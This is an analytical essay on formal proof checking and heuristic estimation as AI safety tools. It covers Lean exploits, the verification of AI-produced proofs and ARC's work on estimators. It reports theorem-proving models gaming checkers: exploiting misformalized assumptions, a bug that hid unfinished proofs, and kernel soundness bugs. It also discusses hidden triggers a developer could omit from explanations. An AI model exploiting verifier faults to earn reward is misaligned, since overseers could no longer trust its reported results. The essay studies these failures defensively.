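Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is false if it lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. For example, 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept a very short proof of the statement's negation, and someone could then announce a machine-checked refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem in which every step was correct.

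Mistakes in a theorem's assumptions are more useful to a model that earns reward for proofs. Suppose an exercise assumes that x^(1/2) = 3 and asks for a proof that x = 9. If Lean treats 1 and 2 as whole numbers, it rounds the division down, so 1/2 is 0. Since x⁰ is 1, the assumption becomes 1 = 3. Anything follows from a false assumption, so the model can prove that x = 9, or that x = 10, without working out a square root.

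The benchmark miniF2F, a set of competition problems, included one that was wrongly formalized. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, proved it by using the error to derive a contradiction. Reinforcement learning would reward a habit of looking for such mistakes, but one example doesn't show that the model had acquired it.

### Proofs that were never there

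The same model also benefited from a software fault. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, was concerned that the model's proofs of university competition problems were nonsense and had undisclosed missing steps.

Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reproduced the fault in a few lines of code. The command "apply?" makes Lean search its library for a useful result, and a proof that still contains it is unfinished. In Lean 4.9.0, combining this command with a certain technical error hid both the error and the warning that the proof was incomplete, even though Lean never added the theorem to its list of proved results.

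No proof had reached the kernel, so it had not accepted a false one. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a forum discussion begun by GasStationManager (2025), the researcher Jason Rute blamed DeepSeek for trusting Lean's outer layer too much. A training program that treats "no errors" as success will give a reward even when the theorem has disappeared. Rute proposed that checkers also compare the theorems before and after and list the axioms that each proof uses.

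In one of the affected proofs, the missing step could not be proved because of a coding error, rather than any mathematical difficulty. The proof needed the fact that the average of m numbers is at least the m-th root of their product. The model wrote the root as the product raised to the power 1/m, but it used whole-number division, which makes 1/m equal to 0 when m is 2 or more. The root was then always 1, so the step as written required the average to be at least 1. This is false for 0.1 and 0.1, whose average is 0.1.

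Nobody in the discussion had seen the model's reasoning, and Rute thought the model might have considered the step legitimate. Either way, training would favour a trick that gets more problems marked as solved than honest proofs do.

GasStationManager argues that developers should expect such faults and suggests adding theorems known to be false to the training set. Any accepted "proof" of one reveals a fault in the checker. This works well against a trick that the model uses constantly and badly against a rare one. If the model tries the trick on one problem in 1,000, the chance that it avoids all of 100 false theorems is

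0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

GasStationManager also worries that discarding every model caught this way would select for models that avoid the traps. Rute adds that a language model may not try to prove a blatantly false statement.

Another suggestion was to have a language model read the proofs. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both detected the unfinished "apply?" step without using Lean. But they also rejected a proof that had passed the proof checkers, written by the same prover, because they couldn't interpret its compressed commands. A model used as a judge can therefore expose a fault in a proof checker, but it can't replace the checker.

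The damage to DeepSeek's published results seems to have been limited. *ProofGate*, an audit of 635 proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and another model, Kimina-Prover, found no skipped steps and no extra axioms except those needed to trust Lean's compiler. Some provers use the compiler to run a calculation quickly instead of having the kernel repeat it, so readers must also trust the compiler, which is a large program.

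### Faults in the kernel

Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest. According to Lean's reference manual, a trusted person first writes the statement to be proved. Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment and exports it as data, so that malicious code can't interfere with the check. It then replays the proof through Lean's kernel and confirms that the result matches the trusted statement. Comparator's documentation shows settings that permit only three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice.

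Comparator would have caught the DeepSeek fault, but it still relies on the kernel. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs that could have let a malicious program prove any statement. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and comparator was safe from it, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026). The other could get past comparator, according to notes published six days later (Lean, 2026).

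The second bug came to light after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The proof had no visible gaps, but within three days Kiran Gopinathan had reduced it to a short proof of a plainly false statement. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The alarm was easy to raise because few people would believe such a disproof, and a false proof of something everyone expected to be true might have gone unnoticed for longer.

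The usual defence is to run several kernels written by different people in different languages. Lean (2026) keeps a public collection of them, since a disagreement between two kernels reveals a bug that neither would catch alone. But Kumar also showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Another option is to prove the checker itself correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a kernel written in Lean partly for this purpose.

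### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. Their positions are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with the company's model Claude for about six weeks and released a proof on November 20, 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

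The formal statement was the easiest part to trust. It fits on one line and was already in Mathlib; *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described this work the year before. Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the statement, so they could not have adjusted it to suit the proof. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also tested whether the result implied other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. If the formal definition had contained an error, some of those implications would probably have failed.

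Sutherland also checked for hidden assumptions and tampering. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that every file compiled, that the five main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and that rebuilding the project on an isolated machine produced an identical file of more than 61 billion bytes.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers on an exported copy that contained no executable code. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Another program had to check those proofs, so the result still depends on trusting some software. But a false proof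 would have had to pass every checker, months after Lean's developers had fixed the known faults.

This is strong evidence that a formal check can withstand optimization by a very capable system. Alpöge and Claude searched for six weeks, which gave them many chances to find an argument that only looked right. A human reading 17 million lines would have been easy to fool, but an argument's persuasiveness has no effect on whether the kernel accepts it.

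Lean's check also doesn't reward a proof for being comprehensible. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof very likely correct but said that no human understood it yet. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that Alpöge does not understand all of its arguments. On November 25 a version of 76,000 lines appeared, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed both versions. The shorter one is about 230 times smaller and perhaps much easier to learn from, but Lean's check gives the same result for both. A developer who wanted proofs that people can follow would have to reward something besides passing that check, and an AI could game that reward.

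### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Formal checks covered only part of the work OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts. Most came from one fixed procedure that averaged about three hours of computation per result, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code.

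OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. It also revised 14 others. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had been formalized in Lean, which fits the idea that formal checking would have caught the error. But this is weak evidence, because 55% of the manuscripts had no code and a single mistake caused all three withdrawals.

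Lean code doesn't guarantee that a manuscript's main claim is right. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found that in around 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, an impressive but different result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that the manuscript "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

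Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Buzzard had looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant, one of which had a formal proof.

### The proof and the paper beside it

Even when the Lean code proves the right theorem, it may not follow the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a small example. The task is to show that

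p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write this argument in Lean. The factorization is wrong, since it gives −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. The model found the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who took that as confirmation of the original argument would have been mistaken.

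They found similar differences in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. A lemma in the written paper controls m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean lemma uses m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof relies on a different calculation. The Lean proof still establishes the main theorem, and Hansen agrees, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

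Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This result is about arbitrary texts, so a person can still compare one lemma with its Lean version, as they did.

The written paper, like commentary beside a compact proof, may give a plausible explanation of why the theorem is true, but the kernel never checks that explanation against the Lean code.

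The gap between a theorem and its announcement can be larger. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which it described as part of another Millennium Prize problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the Lean code released later proves only a weak form of existence, which the prize's official description rules out unless other techniques establish further properties. More checking by the kernel won't settle this dispute, because it is about the theorem's significance.

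### Trusting only the checker

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that powerful AI systems write software together with proofs that it meets a specification. Their safety proposal relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. People would run only software whose proofs pass a small checker, and they could rely on that checker without having to trust the AI or understand its work.

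The Riemann proof supports what might once have seemed the least realistic part of this proposal. An AI produced an argument that no person could follow, and within a day mathematicians had good grounds to rely on it. The July bugs are a reason for caution about the word "small", since even a compact, heavily inspected kernel had faults. GasStationManager observes that if people came to depend on proofs from systems smarter than they are, the proof checker could become the highest-stakes software they own, while training would still reward models for breaking it.

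Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that claims about the physical world are hard to state formally. The definition of the zeta function specifies it fully, so a one-line theorem about it can be complete. A claim that a laboratory machine will never help anyone make a dangerous virus depends on biology, the machine's actual parts and what its users do with the output. A proof would apply only to a model of these things, and the kernel can't check whether the model is accurate.

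A defender can reply that engineers can write the doubtful assumptions down as axioms and then test or monitor each one. The Lean project that the Ethereum Foundation reviewed does something similar. Its proofs about SP1, a system for proving that programs ran correctly, rest on four explicit axioms. One is that a particular interface is disabled, which someone can confirm by inspecting the system. Writing assumptions down is a real advantage over an informal safety argument, which may leave some unstated, but it helps much less when the assumption is that nobody will find a new way to misuse the machine.

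Narrower claims are more promising. In the discussion under *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, one participant recommends writing software directly in Lean, so that no translation separates the program from the proof and only the compiler could introduce an error. Another answers that a gap would remain between what someone wants, what they say they want and what another person writes in Lean. Writing directly in Lean removes translation errors, which proof checkers can deal with, but nobody in the exchange offers a formal way to close the gap the second participant describes.

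## Formal explanations that estimate instead of prove

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, which is why the bounds from compact proofs get so loose. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) give an extreme example in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Proving how colliding particles will spread through a large enough simulated space would require proving that the particles almost never organise themselves into living things. Physicists make good predictions without that proof by treating the particles as independent.

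Christiano and colleagues want to make this kind of guess formal enough for a computer to check. They worked at ARC, the nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs.

### A best guess that arguments can revise

A proof checker answers "proved", "disproved" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator is a program that always gives a number, its best guess at some quantity, and revises the number when it receives formal arguments. If no argument connects two quantities, it treats them as independent:

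E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y]

Christiano and colleagues use the term "presumption of independence" for assuming that quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. Mathematicians do this informally. Roughly one number in ten between 10,000 and 10,100 is prime, so x and x + 2 should both be prime for about one x in a hundred. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, but once someone points out that one of those is always even, the estimate drops to zero.

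A small circuit shows the revision step by step. Let a, b, c and d be random bits, and let three gates compute

X = a or b

Y = a or c

Z = (not a) or d

The circuit outputs 1 if X, Y and Z are all 1. Each gate outputs 1 three quarters of the time, so the estimate before any argument is ¾ · ¾ · ¾ = 27/64.

Suppose someone then points out that X and Y share the input a. If a is 1, both gates give 1. If a is 0, both give 1 only a quarter of the time. The probability that both give 1 is therefore 5/8 instead of 9/16, and the estimate rises to 5/8 · ¾ = 30/64. In a second argument, they add that Z also depends on a, in the opposite direction. When a is 1, the circuit outputs 1 half the time, and when a is 0, it outputs 1 a quarter of the time.

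| What the estimator has received | Estimate |
|---|---|
| No arguments | 27/64 (42.2%) |
| X and Y share a | 30/64 (46.9%) |
| X, Y and Z all share a | 24/64 (37.5%) |

The last figure is exact, since 6 of the 16 possible inputs give 1.

### True arguments that mislead

The first argument was correct, but it doubled the error from 3/64 to 6/64. Someone who wanted a high estimate could present that argument and leave out the second. Such cherry-picking is the formal counterpart of a persuasive false explanation, and it is harder to catch because every statement in it is true. Valid proofs don't have this weakness, because a proved bound holds no matter how someone selected it.

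Christiano and colleagues give an example of how far selectively chosen arguments can move an estimate from the true value. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 10,000 terms, each 1 or −1, and each argument computes one term. If 5,050 of the terms are 1, the sum is 100. The initial estimate of 0 is close, but someone who reveals only the 4,950 negative terms can lower it to −4,950.

Even letting an opponent reveal terms on the other side may not correct the estimate. Take 300 terms, of which 100 equal 2 and 200 equal −1, so that the sum is 0. One debater reveals the 2s and the other the −1s. After 100 turns each, the estimate is 200 − 100 = 100, because each 2 shifts it more than each −1. It returns to 0 only if the second debater gets to reveal the remaining terms. In the infinite sums that Christiano and colleagues study, the second debater never catches up, and the estimate grows without limit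 although the true sum is finite. Unlike the dishonest side in an obfuscated argument, neither debater has hidden a false step. Christiano and colleagues also construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but whose estimate selected arguments can swing between those two values forever.

A sensible person who heard only one side's arguments would discount them. If a lobbyist's strongest argument were weak, that would be evidence against the lobbyist's position. A heuristic estimator can't make such adjustments, because it receives the arguments without any information about who chose them or how.

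### Properties that would prevent it

Christiano and colleagues don't expect any estimator, however good, to get closer to the truth with every valid argument. If one did, cherry-picking would be impossible. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and someone proves that A is 1. The best guess for their sum rises from 0 to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the new guess is further from the truth, even though an ideal reasoner would have made the same revision.

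They aim for a weaker property, which is that for a quantity people already understand well, one good argument should keep the estimate near the right value no matter what other arguments anyone adds. The full account of how a affects the circuit should be such an argument, since no further fact about the circuit is a good reason to move away from 24/64. An honest party could then protect an estimate from a dishonest party. But someone still has to find and present the good argument, and no known estimator has this property over a wide range of problems. Their infinite sums show that it can't hold for every quantity. So far the problem seems confined to such badly behaved quantities, and they concede that a subtler version affecting ordinary ones would call the whole project into question.

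Even the basic requirements are hard to meet together. Christiano and colleagues list six:

1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Estimates add up, so the estimate of X + Y is the estimate of X plus that of Y.
3. The estimator respects proofs.
4. Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
5. Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
6. Quantities with no known connection count as independent.

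The fifth requirement at least prevents anyone from changing an estimate by making the same point twice. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all six requirements.

Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, fails only the third. It tracks averages and correlations through a calculation and sets any correlation it hasn't computed to zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the correlation between X and Y is 0.9, and so is that between Y and Z. If nobody has computed the one between X and Z, the method takes it to be 0 and estimates

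E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2

A square can't have a negative average. Guessing 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing correlation would give a sensible average of 0.42, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient way to extend this fix to more complicated relationships.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. How to state this requirement correctly is still an open question, according to ARC's *Research update* on the paper.

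### Surprise accounting

ARC also has a proposal for scoring explanations. Its post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) measures how surprising a behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation, and then adds a charge for the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both parts are in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The explanation's part counts the places where it "just worked out" for no apparent reason.

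The post's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| As above, plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| As above, plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

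An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing it makes each of the 256 results less surprising. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates brings barely any net benefit. The last pattern shows that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, and "this or its opposite" is always true. That explanation amounts to a proof, but explanations that fall short of one also get partial credit.

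Counting the explanation's length in the total removes the incentive for some kinds of gaming. Invented detail can survive in a description of activations if it doesn't hurt reconstruction, but here any detail that doesn't reduce the remaining surprise raises the total. Picking the luckiest of 1,024 candidate explanations might reduce the surprise by about 10 bits by chance, but specifying which one was picked adds 10 bits to the explanation.

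The score can penalize cherry-picking if someone can observe the outcome. In the four-input circuit above, the total surprise of the 16 results rises from 15.4 bits before any argument to 15.7 after the misleading one, not counting the penalty for the argument itself. But that calculation uses the true results. When estimating the chance of a failure that nobody has ever seen, there is no result to compare with the estimate.

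There is also no exact rule for how many bits to count for an explanation. Christiano and colleagues considered counting length alone but thought it too crude, since some steps are more of a coincidence than others. Without an agreed rule, two people could score the same explanation differently, and optimization would select for whatever the rule in use undercounts.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

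All this assumes that surprising behaviour has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed the informal principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

Suppose a circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It would be a surprising coincidence if no input ending in n zeros produced an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output does so with probability 1 in 1,024. If the outputs were random, about 1,024 of those inputs would be expected to produce a match, and the chance of no matches would be roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits still have no matches, including one that flips every bit, for the obvious reason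 that it turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program such that, for every circuit with the property, some reasonably short piece of advice makes the program accept, and for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The second feature, protection against persuasive false explanations, is weaker than the soundness of a proof checker. The program may accept some circuits that lack the property, which ARC considers inevitable. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest would have a fair chance of having the property, so the program would have to accept that structure as a good enough reason, even for circuits where the property fails. A trained network is also very different from a random circuit, and a developer with something to hide could pick a circuit that the program wrongly accepts.

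The conjecture still appears to be open. If the 99% were 100%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, an unsolved problem about whether every true statement of a certain kind has a short proof. ARC suspects that even if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. ARC says a refutation might lead it to give up its belief that neural networks are explainable in ARC's sense. A proof would show that short advice exists, but not that anyone can find it.

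The principle also has to allow for luck. ARC's Jacob Hilton points out that 10 bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% probability, about ten will occur by chance. An explanation is needed only when clearly more than ten occur.

### Tests against sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that an estimator that works from the weights can always do at least as well with the same computation, given a suitable explanation of the network. Such an estimator must not extrapolate from inputs it has checked to inputs it hasn't. If its estimate is 0 and it then checks a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and all give 1, it may raise the estimate only to 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would give an estimate near 1. This restriction is meant for models that might behave well only when tested.

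The conjecture's first version let the explanation simply state the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring one explanation to work for random questions about the network. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a forum discussion, describes the aim as a single explanation, about as large as the network and not tailored to a particular question.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), also from ARC, reports the most detailed tests, on networks made only of MLP layers with random weights. For a single neuron that computes max(0, x), where x follows the standard normal distribution, calculus gives an average output of 0.399, while an estimate from ten thousand samples would typically be off by about 0.006. For a whole network, Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, which passes averages, correlations and some higher-order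 relationships from layer to layer and ignores the rest.

In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of computation when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when there were four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed depth, the method beats sampling once the network is wide enough, at least for polynomial neurons and small target errors.

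Sampling is weakest at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The team tested the estimator on cases in which an output neuron's input exceeded a high threshold, and gave it about as much computation as 5,695 samples would use. That many samples would usually contain no events with a probability near 1 in 570,000, but the estimator's typical error for such events was under 30% of the true probability.

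Wu and colleagues also trained a network on the estimator's output, one of the few tests of optimization against a formal estimate. A student network 8 neurons wide learned to imitate a random teacher 16 neurons wide by lowering the estimated difference between them. It learned well, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. The researchers suggest this may be because the method's guarantees cover random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. The experiment is a mild test because the student had no incentive to hide anything.

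*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) reports similar results on other problems, with methods that compete with sampling on random logic formulas and random matrices. There are far fewer results for trained networks, but ARC wrote a heuristic explanation of the small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Its estimate came much closer to their true accuracy than the proved bounds did, because it approximated the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst.

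### Explanations from whoever trained the model

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the intended use. Developers would record structure as it forms during training, feed it to an estimator, estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and then train the model to lower that estimate. Omitting a correlation could make the estimate far too low. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the estimate is 10⁻¹⁸. If one hidden trigger sets off all three, the true probability could be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times greater. Training against the estimate could make each condition rarer, as intended, or it could link the conditions in a way that the estimator doesn't track.

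A developer could also know about the trigger and leave it out of the explanation. Under widely held cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection of a finished network can find every behaviour someone might have hidden in it. An outsider with only the weights and the developer's explanation therefore can't rely on finding what the explanation omits. Random questions would expose a generally poor explanation, but one that is wrong only on a one-in-a-billion trigger would pass almost all of them.

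The source of an explanation matters much more for an estimate than for a valid proof, which holds whoever supplies it. If a developer reports a low estimate, the true value could still be high because the explanation left something out. The developer is best placed to know about such an omission and also has the most to gain from not disclosing it.

ARC proposes building the explanation while the model trains, when each new piece of structure is visible as it appears. A fixed procedure would observe the same random choices and data as the training run and use about as much computation, roughly doubling the total computation. This would leave less room for cherry-picking, since nobody would select which findings to include. But an outside auditor would need to watch the run or confirm that the record of it was genuine, and would have to trust that the procedure misses nothing important. ARC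 doesn't yet have such a procedure. In its post, ARC says it has not fully understood even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".
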